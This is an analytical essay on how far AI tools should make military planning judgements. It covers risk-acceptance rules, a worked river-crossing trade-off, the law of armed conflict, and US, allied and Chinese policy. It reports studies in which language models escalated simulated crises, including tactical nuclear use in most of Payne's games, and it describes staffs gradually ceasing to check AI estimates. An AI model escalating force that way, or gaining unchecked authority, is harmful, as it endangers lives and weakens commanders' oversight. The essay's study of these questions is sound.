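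The higher the risk rating, the higher the authority needed to accept the risk. Commanders must tell their subordinates how much risk they will tolerate, and a subordinate who cannot bring a risk within that limit must pass the decision up the chain. ATP 5-19 leaves each command to specify who may accept each level of risk. One example is *Policy 23-64, Commander’s Risk Management and Risk Decision Authority* (2023), from U.S. Army Garrison Fort Huachuca in Arizona.

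| Level of risk | Who may accept it | Can that person delegate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The civilian director responsible for the activity | Yes, in writing, to the next supervisor down |
| Medium | The same director | No |
| High | The garrison commander | Only to the deputy, when the commander is absent |
| Extremely high | The senior commander, who is a general | No |

Fort Huachuca's policy covers the activities of a peacetime base. A brigade in combat would set different limits, but the same reasoning applies. The base's commander wanted whoever accepts a risk to control the resources needed to fix the hazard, and the U.S. Army manual contains the same principle. Planning software doesn't meet this condition because, unlike a general worried about a river crossing, it has no extra engineers to send.

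Under these rules, the risk rating also determines who decides. Suppose an AI tool rates a river crossing as high risk when an experienced engineer would have called it extremely high. Under a policy like Fort Huachuca's, a colonel would make the decision, and the general might never hear of it. Controls can also change who decides. ATP 5-19 says that very effective controls can lower a hazard from extremely high to medium, which under Fort Huachuca's policy moves the decision from a general to a civilian director. The lower rating is valid only if the troops carry out the controls. If software rates the risk on the assumption that engineers will clear the road by midnight, a validator should check that assumption before anyone uses the rating to assign the decision.

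### Two plans for one river

Suppose the brigade's staff has two plans for crossing the river. Plan A has a 10% chance of failure and 30 expected casualties. Plan B uses a second crossing point, which cuts the chance of failure to 4% but raises expected casualties to 32. Both casualty figures are averages that include the brigade's losses if the crossing fails. U.S. Army advice to staffs separates risk to force from risk to mission, and these plans trade one against the other.

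The Army's risk grid gives both plans the same rating, so it can't be used to choose between them. Mission failure counts as catastrophic. If the staff describes a 10% chance of failure as "occasional" and a 4% chance as "seldom", both plans are high risk. But the manual also describes a frequent event as one that will happen at some point in about 500 exposures. By that measure, both chances of failure are frequent and both plans are extremely high risk. The decision could therefore go to either of two commanders, depending on which description the staff uses.

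To choose between the plans, someone has to decide how bad failure is. Let W be the number of casualties, beyond the brigade's own losses, that would be as bad as failing to cross. The total harm is then 30 + 0.10W for plan A and 32 + 0.04W for plan B. Plan B is better only if 0.06W is greater than 2, so W must exceed about 33. A commander who thinks failure is as bad as 20 further casualties should pick plan A, and one who thinks it is as bad as 50 should pick plan B.

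A better assessment can change the choice. If a new forecast of the river's level raised plan B's chance of failure to 8%, the gap between the plans would shrink to two percentage points, and W would have to exceed 100. If a closer look at the enemy raised plan A's chance of failure to 14% while plan B's stayed at 4%, a W of just over 20 would be enough. An AI system that found either of these things would help the commander, but its finding would not determine the value of W.

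Some of W is a matter of fact. If the brigade fails, the division may have to attack somewhere else, and software might estimate that this would cause 40 casualties in another brigade. Anyone who counts those soldiers equally would choose plan B on that basis alone. But failure may also mean that a besieged town has to hold out for another day without help, or that an ally loses confidence. Data can describe those outcomes but can't determine how many soldiers' lives it is worth losing to avoid them, so someone with authority over the operation has to decide.

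Software can produce a number for W, but the ways of doing so mostly hide the problem. A program could infer W from the commander's past decisions, but that only predicts what the commander would choose, mistakes included. A developer could also build in a default, as COA-GPT's scoring did, but in a real headquarters that would mean a programmer had decided how much a soldier's life should count.

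Separating risk assessment from risk acceptance is useful, but assessment also involves human judgement. Naval Safety Command's *Risk Management Guide 2026* (2026) describes risk assessment as a qualitative process that incorporates the commander's judgement, and the U.S. Army advice calls the colour ratings subjective. To arrive at 10%, somebody had to decide whether taking the far bank a day late counts as failure. The commander needs to see that definition of failure along with the percentage.

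### What the law asks of planners

Four reasons recur for keeping such judgements with people, and the legal one is the most specific. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats these precautions as customary law that binds every state. Because the article covers those who "plan" an attack, the duties apply to staff officers as well as the commander who gives the order.

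The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, reads these rules as requiring the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make the judgements themselves. It says decision-support systems must be designed so that combatants can do this. Jensen, a law professor, disagrees, arguing that Article 57 requires an analysis but not that a human perform it. He thinks the standard should be the best possible application of the law, which may be better than humans can achieve. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who argued in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but should not become an end in itself.

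The drafting history does not settle whether those who "plan or decide" must be human. The negotiators argued about which ranks the phrase should cover. Switzerland feared that the phrase would burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibilities, and announced that it would apply the duties only to high commands. Austria, Sweden and others had similar worries. According to the official commentary, a very large majority wanted a single rule that would also cover a junior officer in close combat. Everyone seems to have assumed that planners were people. The ICRC's supporters can conclude that the text addresses people, while Jensen can reply that the negotiators never considered an alternative and so did not rule one out.

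Jensen argues persuasively that a person need not perform every part of the analysis. The duty itself seems harder to transfer to software, since a program cannot break a treaty or stand trial for doing so. Suppose the brigade plans to shell the far bank before it crosses, and there is a village nearby. The officers planning the bombardment may use AI to estimate how many villagers remain, but if they have no idea how it produced the estimate, they can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the target. The same standard might also require them to use an AI tool if it detects civilians more reliably than they do.

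States have not settled whether this legal reason would still apply if AI became more accurate. On the ICRC's reading it would, because the law requires a person's judgement. On Jensen's reading, a system that applied the rules better than people do would meet the standard, and the legal objection to it would no longer apply.

The law also covers only part of the list. Article 57 opens with a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which would include moving a fuel convoy through the village, but it doesn't protect the brigade's own soldiers. The article gives a reason to keep people responsible for the bombardment, but not for requiring a person to make the decision to accept 30 casualties among the troops.

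### Somebody to answer for the result

Command responsibility covers those troops, at least in its broader sense from military custom, in which a commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do. In its narrower legal sense, the term means that commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and decentralised command, makes the usual argument that a court can convict and punish a commander who errs, but not a robot. The article concedes that people judge machines more harshly than each other; the public turns against robot taxis, for example, once one hits a child, even if the taxis have fewer accidents than human drivers. It still defends the demand for accountability, because people need protection from arbitrary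 acts of the state and need courts that can correct the state's mistakes.

AI could leave an accountability gap, in which a decision turns out badly and nobody is properly to blame. In the river example, the commander might have relied on a tool with a good record, the staff officer might have checked everything on the checklist, and the developer might never have heard of the river. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) adds another group, the integrators, who fit a model into an existing organisation. According to the paper, blame usually goes to "design faults" or "user error", so nobody looks at the integrators. Yet an integrator might have decided that the commander's screen should show a single risk score, which would hide the trade-off between casualties and failure that the commander most needs to see.

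Accountability would remain a reason to keep these judgements for humans even if AI became more accurate. If bad decisions fell from ten in a hundred to one, the families of soldiers killed as a result of that one would still be entitled to an answer from somebody.

But the argument doesn't establish everything the Fort Polk captains want it to. It requires a person who can answer for the decision, and that could be whoever chose to let the software decide. Jensen reports the reply, made in the debate on autonomous weapons, that responsibility has never rested only on the person who pulls the trigger and would extend to those who send an autonomous system into battle. Commanders already answer for decisions made by lieutenants they could not supervise at the time.

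The comparison with lieutenants has limits, because a commander has trained the lieutenant, can ask what happened, and can remove the lieutenant from the post. Blame also has to be fair to improve anyone's conduct. Punishing a colonel for an AI error that no officer could have detected would teach other officers very little, and might make them reluctant to approve plans. So accountability supports a more modest rule: the person who answers for a decision must have had the time and information to disagree with it. Setting limits in advance and checking a sample may be enough for a routine fuel delivery. But if a night crossing will probably kill people, it's hard to see how a commander could meet that condition without considering that particular crossing.

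### Owning the decision

Some officers hold that a person must make the decision to risk lives even if accountability could be arranged another way. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) write about war games at the US Army War College and fear that AI will separate violence from human moral agency. They say a good commander has an emotional bond with the troops and an intuitive sense of their morale. They also want staff officers to treat a problem as if its outcome affected them personally, because a person will have to brief the plan and answer for the consequences.

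The argument is better based on what soldiers are owed than on a commander's emotional bond with them, since a commander who is fond of one battalion may well send another. Soldiers ordered to cross a river under fire risk death for a purpose. It seems reasonable for them to expect that somebody has weighed their lives against that purpose and could explain the result to them, or to their parents. In the example, that means somebody has actually thought about W. Software can print a paragraph explaining why failure would be worse than 33 casualties, but unless somebody holds that view, it isn't anyone's reason for giving the order.

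Commanders often fall short of this standard, and did so long before AI. They sign documents late at night that they have barely read. These failures don't remove their obligation to their soldiers.

The moral argument does not depend on AI making mistakes, so it would still apply to a better AI. It does allow commanders to use AI extensively. Commanders own a decision if they study the AI estimate, understand what drives it and can state their reasons for adopting the recommended plan, but not if they accept the risk just because the score was green.

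The argument is strongest for accepting risk, authorising force and setting the intent, which all involve deciding what is worth dying or killing for. It is weaker for choosing the decisive operation, which is mostly a question of what will work. If software became clearly better at answering that question, the argument would give a commander little reason to ignore the software's answer.

### Decisions without a precedent

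The remaining reason is that AI may be unable to make these judgements. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that command requires abductive reasoning, which they describe as drawing inferences about problems that nobody has met before. In their view, generative AI's design limits it to inductive reasoning, in which it predicts from patterns in past data.

Wilcox and Metcalf's evidence is an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army officers on the basic course for strategists had to develop US policy positions in response to a Chinese cyber attack, using Scale AI's planning tool, Donovan. The lead facilitator noticed that the students' proposals never addressed Taiwan, and remarked that this had kept happening since Taiwan dropped out of the news. Taiwan was not mentioned in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the software failed to prompt the group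 towards something new.

The exercise only weakly supports Wilcox and Metcalf's claim. The students missed Taiwan too, so it cannot show that people are better at spotting such gaps. The facilitator noticed the omission by comparing these students with earlier ones, which is a clear example of induction. Analysts have written about Taiwan in connection with almost every kind of crisis between the United States and China, so a model trained on their work had plenty of material. More likely, the tool relied too heavily on the documents it was given. Wilcox and Metcalf do not mention anyone asking it what the scenario had left out, and they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

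The claim that this limit is "by design" is also hard to defend. If a model reads that a convoy has stopped and suggests a blown bridge as the cause, it is inferring an explanation, whatever one calls the process inside it. Models have improved a good deal since the version the students used.

Gallitelli, an Italian army major, notes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) that intelligence officers need both deduction from the enemy's doctrine and induction from its recent operations. Both rely on the past, so officers cannot use either to predict when an enemy will act unconventionally. His main example is the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the totals did not measure the enemy's determination to keep fighting. According to a later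 study he cites, only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

This example is a good warning against optimising whatever is easiest to count, and a tool that ranks plans by expected casualties deserves the same suspicion. But people both chose the measure and falsified it, so the example doesn't show that human judgement is safer in itself. It does support having someone ask whether the numbers measure the right thing.

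Müller and colleagues point to a problem of evidence in decisions to go to war, each of which typically involves a new enemy. If a government starts a war on an AI system's advice, nobody can ever know what would have happened otherwise, whereas a navy can find out that its codes have failed because the enemy reads the messages and acts on them. The brigade at the river faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If it follows plan B and crosses with 35 casualties, it will never learn how plan A would have gone.

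Human commanders face the same difficulty. Intuition develops through repeated practice with clear feedback, and war offers little of either. Wilcox and Metcalf cite Lawrence Freedman, a historian of command, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. They take his finding as a reason to distrust machines that look for patterns, but it is equally a reason to doubt a general who relies on experience.

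Unlike the arguments from accountability and ownership, this one depends on AI being worse than people at unfamiliar problems. It may justify caution with a particular tool, but it would no longer apply if a later tool did better. An armed force that reserved judgements for humans for this reason alone could find its rule out of date within a few years.

### What models do with force

Researchers have tested AI more directly on authorising force than on any other judgement, usually in simulated international crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models. In each run, one model played all eight invented countries for fourteen turns, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The runs started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyber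 attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and tended to build up arms even from the neutral start. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual safety training, was the model most prone to violence.

Unlike that experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. In it, 214 national-security experts worked in teams to play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the teams' decisions. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models were more aggressive in some versions of the game and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. When the researchers had the models simulate a team discussion before deciding, the simulated players agreed far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models'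 choices, which is a serious flaw in a tool meant to represent how different people would decide.

The models in both studies are now out of date. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, used more recent ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.

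At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever gave way or withdrew; at most, they reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

No people played Payne's game, so the alarming 95% figure can't be compared with how often humans would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. The models had no population to lose, and they may well have treated the crisis as a game to be won. Advising a brigade staff is also very different from playing a head of state. In the War College exercise, the students ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the one Donovan first recommended, but that doesn't show which policy was wiser.

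The effect of the deadline is more relevant to planning. A staff always has a deadline, and officers might not guess that mentioning it could change how much force the software recommends. The three models in Payne's study also behaved differently from one another, so a vendor that replaces the model inside a planning platform may change its advice on force. For now, these are good practical reasons to keep the authorisation of force with people, though better models could remove those reasons.

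### If AI judges better

If an AI system comes to choose better than commanders do, every judgement reserved for humans will lead to greater losses on average. Suppose a commander considers failure at the river as bad as 50 casualties. Counting both casualties and the risk of failure, plan A's expected losses are equivalent to 35 casualties and plan B's to 34. If the commander is tired, or attached to plan A because it was the first idea, and overrules software that recommends plan B, the mistake adds the equivalent of one casualty on average, or a hundred over a hundred such decisions. A soldier might reasonably prefer better odds to a commander who has agonised over the choice.

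Much of this objection is about assessment, and on that point it is correct. None of the four reasons requires a commander to go without a better forecast of the river or a better estimate of losses. "Human-only" should therefore usually have its weak meaning here, which allows AI to inform the judgement.

"Judges better" needs a standard when the judgement is about acceptance. Two AI systems with identical and perfectly accurate forecasts would choose different plans if one set W at 20 and the other at 50, and no one could tell from the casualty returns which value was right. Software may well apply a given weight more consistently than a person does, but that doesn't give it the authority to choose the weight.

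A harder version of the objection is that the commander could set W at 50 in the morning and let the software pick the plans for the rest of the day. A human would still have set the weight, and no tired officer could spoil the choice of plans. The experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled lend this some support, since adding a person to an AI that outperformed them tended to make the results worse.

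Armed forces already set limits in advance for some decisions. Commanders tell subordinates how much risk they will tolerate, then leave them to decide within that limit. On warships, people decide when to switch on the Phalanx gun, which can then fire at incoming missiles without approval for each shot because nobody could give it in time. Setting limits in advance makes sense for decisions that are frequent, similar and urgent. Requiring a person to make each one would lead to deaths for the sake of a principle.

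A brigade's main crossing is a different kind of decision because it happens once, and the right weight to give the bridge against casualties can change within hours. If the division shifts its main attack elsewhere at noon, taking the bridge may justify fewer casualties than it did that morning, but software still using the morning's weight would accept as many as before. There is also time to ask the commander, who can spend ten minutes of a 23-hour planning cycle on two plans and four numbers without delaying anyone.

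Even with good information and enough time, a commander will sometimes reject the better plan. Keeping the judgement human means accepting some of the resulting losses, and an armed force should try to find out how large they are. It could have commanders record in plain words how bad they think failure would be, and give a reason whenever they depart from the software's recommendation. It could then replay the rejected plans many times in exercises, which is impossible in war. If commanders kept choosing against their own stated priorities and losing more soldiers as a result, there would be a strong case for letting software choose the plan in more kinds of operation. A commander would still have to say what the operation was worth and be accountable for that judgement.

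## What do states and armed forces now require?

The captains at Fort Polk kept five judgements for people because they thought officers should make them, though no regulation required it. As of late 2026, many documents address human control of military AI, but they differ greatly in force. Law binds a staff whatever its superiors prefer. Binding policy, such as a Pentagon directive, works like an order, but the department that issued it can usually change or waive it. Doctrine describes how forces should normally operate and leaves room for judgement. Declarations commit governments politically, but no court enforces them.

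The law of armed conflict already binds planners through Article 57 and command responsibility, but it has no rule on who drafts a plan. The most detailed rules on AI cover weapons. Most rules that cover planning software require only "appropriate" human judgement or set no specific requirement for it.

### The American rule on weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is binding Department of Defense policy. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if, for example, its algorithms or expected missions differ substantially from those approved.

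A planning staff could use a rule like the last one whenever a vendor replaces the language model inside its platform. But the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover software that drafts the brigade's plan to seize the bridge, even if the plan sends a battalion across the ford under fire.

It is also unclear what "appropriate" means. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the setting. The Congressional Research Service (2026) adds that the requirement does not mean a human is in the loop.

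The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. It sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That may describe how the forces behave.

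The directive may also have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the new version was due by 3 September. No new version appears to be public. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, so Congress could know of a revision before the public does.

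### Orders to use AI in planning

In its AI strategy memorandum, the US Department of War (2026) orders the forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning". The scope of its Agent Network project starts at campaign planning, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The memorandum does not divide planning tasks between people and software or require anyone to check a draft.

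Several of the strategy's orders make checking harder. Vendors must be able to supply new models within 30 days of public release, which may leave a staff little time to learn one before the next arrives. The department will base future funding decisions mainly on figures for usage and effect on the mission, but a count of users rises by the same amount whether an officer spends an hour on an estimate or accepts it unread. The strategy also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a model does and what its users intend.

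The strategy sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements". Most American rules on human judgement are non-statutory. The strategy lists testing, certification and approval to run software on military networks among the barriers, but does not specify whether the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09. An officer who cites a Pentagon policy to justify a slow review still has a weaker case than one who can cite a statute.

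The department's five ethical principles for AI, which date from February 2020 and are reproduced in the directive, cover all its uses of AI, including planning tools. The first requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. A logistics officer who forwards an AI estimate without reading it would arguably breach this principle. The third requires personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. The January strategy did not repeal these principles by name, but it ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy's instructions.

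NSPM-11 outranks the strategy and covers AI across the national security agencies. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed. A planning tool that discards reports without telling anyone would not fit that definition well. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, not who chooses a course of action.

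NSPM-11 ordered two other documents, due within 90 days, a policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Either could have included a rule on planning tools.

The Army's own requirements are patchy. The Center for Army Lessons Learned advises that a subject expert should always validate the output of the Army's two chatbots, but the center collects good practice and does not issue regulations. The Army's firmest guidance on a planning judgement is its risk management manual, ATP 5-19, which predates the current software. The manual reserves risk decisions for authorised people but does not limit how much of the reasoning a program may supply.

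### Nuclear decisions, and what Congress may add

So far, American statute addresses AI and human decision only for nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 declares a national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. It attaches no penalty to this policy.

A stricter rule lapsed in June 2026. A 2024 framework issued under President Biden had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or executing such a decision. The word "informing" mattered to planners because it extended the rule to analysis given to the president, as well as the president's order. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum on national security AI and its associated guidance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security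 AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as revoking certain restrictions. The classified annex may contain a replacement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for 2027, finished on 10 June, would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Launching would therefore be human-only in the weak sense that a person must make the decision, but software could choose the targets and write the options.

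NOTUS reports that, for conventional operations, the same draft would bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the weapons directive's phrase to planning without defining it any better. The Arms Control Association lists more concrete duties in the draft, including ways for people to intervene, a store of reports on failures and near misses, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Because these records cover only target selection, they would help an investigator find out why software chose a building but not why it dropped the upstream ford, which is a crossing point.

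The House Armed Services Committee's more direct version would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, and it names systems for operational planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". Clark argues for it because the different expertise of people in a conventional planning group provides built-in checks, whereas it is almost impossible to find out how an AI system reached its answer.

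The wording would clearly cover software that proposes ways to attack the bridge. It might also cover the hourly fuel estimate, if that estimate rules out the ford. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told the magazine that planning with AI "begs for legislative oversight". He worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the limits as the tools improved.

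CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes instead to widen the meaning of "weapon", so that software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense for targeting, where choosing and firing may be seconds apart, but it suits planning less well. A tool that drafts a mission analysis selects no targets, and approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding would be an odd requirement for software that officers use to write timelines. Directive 3000.09 would need a separate part for planning, with duties attached to tasks. Just Security notes that it is currently unclear where AI that proposes courses of action falls under the Pentagon's definitions.

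None of this was law in early December 2026. Congress was still working on the bill, and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is stamped 8 December. Congress could change or remove the provisions the two committees wrote in June before the president signs the bill.

### Allies, international texts and China

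In 2021, NATO members agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use that apply to every military use of AI, including the version of Maven that NATO staffs use for planning. The principles call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. An officer satisfies the call for clear responsibility whether they spend three hours on an assessment or sign the software's version after a minute.

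Britain has turned similar principles into procedure. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a mandatory directive for AI across British defence, including software that only advises. It implements principles from 2022 that require clear human responsibility for a system and require its owners to define how people will control it throughout its life. It also relies on designated senior officers who answer for responsible AI in their parts of the ministry. A British headquarters that wanted a course of action generator would have to define the human role beforehand, but it could define that role as approving the result.

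The International Committee of the Red Cross, by contrast, takes a specific position but has no power to compel anyone to follow it. It holds that decision-support systems may help people who plan attacks but must not replace their legal judgement, and that commanders should keep enough time to deliberate. For the brigade, this would apply to the bombardment of the far bank but hardly at all to the fuel estimate.

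The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) is the declaration most relevant to staffs. It expressly counts decision-support systems as military AI. Its signatories agree to train the people who use or approve such systems well enough to make judgements suited to the context and to reduce automation bias. Few other international texts mention automation bias, which is the problem a busy staff is most likely to have.

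The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced broader language. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a text that affirms human responsibility and encourages testing, training and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse it, although the United States had backed the previous summit's text, agreed in Seoul in 2024.

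The UN General Assembly affirmed in Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. The resolution is a recommendation and leaves states to decide which tasks software may do.

China's official statements also concentrate on weapons. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, the government called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for the leading military powers to show restraint. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the position paper nor the joint statement covers ordinary planning.

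Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that many experts doubted AI was trustworthy enough for important military decisions, even as the armed forces pursued "intelligentized" warfare. The South China Morning Post reported in June 2024 that researchers at a Chinese military college had built a virtual commander and given it full authority in computer war games, while people kept actual command. A published experiment is weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters do, and the rules that bind them are mostly secret.

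In the table, "tasks named" refers to planning tasks.

| Instrument | Force | Covers planning tools? | Tasks named | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | Binding US policy | No, only weapons | None | "Appropriate" judgement over force |
| US ethical principles, 2020 | US policy | Yes | None | "Appropriate" judgement and care |
| Department of War AI strategy | Binding US policy | Yes | Campaign planning | None specified |
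| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | Binding US policy | Yes | None | Ability to monitor and correct |
| US Army risk manual | Doctrine | Yes, with any tool | Risk decisions | An authorised person decides |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | Nuclear use only | None | Positive human action |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Not law | Yes, for attacks | Planning attacks | "Appropriate" judgement; AI barred from nuclear launch decisions |
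| House draft for 2027 | Not law | Yes, if they influence the use of force | Operational planning | For the Pentagon to define |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Yes | None | "Appropriate" judgement, clear responsibility |
| UK JSP 936 | Binding UK policy | Yes | None | Defined for each system |
| Red Cross position | Advice | Yes, for the use of force | Planning attacks | People make the legal judgement |
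| Political Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | Yes | None | Trained judgement suited to the context |
| REAIM text, 2026 | Political commitment | Yes | None | Human responsibility |
| UN Resolution 79/239 | Recommendation | Yes | None | None specified beyond existing law |
| Chinese position paper, 2021 | Official statement | Mainly weapons | None | Human control of weapons |

None of these instruments sorts planning tasks into AI-led, AI-supported and human-only work. The Army's risk manual and the nuclear provisions each reserve one decision for humans.

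One defence of such general wording is that planning varies too much for a ministry to decide from a distance whether a brigade's intelligence officer may use an AI summary, and that software changes faster than directives do. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months. But a rule that an intelligence officer must record who drafted an assessment would still apply when the next model arrives. General wording also makes violations hard to establish. If an officer approves a poor plan in ten seconds, an investigator can find very little in the phrase "appropriate judgement" to help decide whether ten seconds was enough.

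### When a supplier tries to set the limits

When states do not set limits on military AI, a company can try to write them into its contract. Anthropic, whose Claude models supplied language functions in Maven, sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restriction and then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

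Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible mass surveillance of a kind the law was not ready for. A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does. If the developer believes that a use is likely to kill the wrong people, a promise that the use will be lawful does not resolve the concern, because the model may still be too unreliable for that use.

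The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and commanders answer for military operations, so a company that can forbid a lawful one has a share of command without answering to voters. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially alter a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A content filter like the one in the mission-analysis tests could also stop a staff's software halfway through a planning cycle.

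Contract limits on use and a supplier's power to change a model remotely are separate problems. A government that dislikes a contract term forbidding some use can negotiate it in peacetime or buy from another supplier. The power to change a model remotely is more dangerous during an operation, but any supplier that updates its own software may have that power, including one that accepts every use the Pentagon wants.

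American courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and in mid-November the September ruling still stood. The judges were deciding whether the government could lawfully treat a supplier this way, so they did not have to decide how much human judgement a military operation needs.

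The government has meanwhile made such limits harder for any company to obtain. The January strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) takes this to mean companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct, but a supplier that insisted on such restrictions would still risk losing its contracts.

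Neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned planning. Even with both in force, a headquarters could have had Claude write an entire plan of attack for a commander to sign. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

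## How does AI gain authority as its outputs become trusted?

Official rules mostly let staffs decide how closely to check an AI draft. A headquarters can therefore hand authority to its software without breaking a rule, rewriting its procedures or even noticing. In this process, called drift, AI gains practical authority over a task without anyone deciding to grant it. Each change tends to look sensible because it saves time on work the software has been doing well.

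### How checks on a fuel estimate fade

Suppose software writes a brigade's fuel estimates. The written procedure requires the logistics officer to validate each estimate against the battalions' fuel returns before anyone plans from it.

In the first month, the officer checks every line and finds mistakes most days. After an update, mistakes become rare and the officer starts checking only the totals. The officer's orders have not changed, but other work is waiting, and checking estimates that are usually correct feels like a waste of time. Annett and Giordano describe this change as a loss of friction. Slow staff work used to force people to pause and reflect, and faster software removes that pause.

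The AI's estimate now reaches planning meetings complete, with a conclusion at the top that anchors the discussion. One morning the conclusion is that the brigade cannot support a crossing at the upstream ford. The officers argue about whether the fuel shortfall is 10% or 15%. If they had started without an estimate, one of them might have asked whether a neighbouring brigade could lend fuel trucks.

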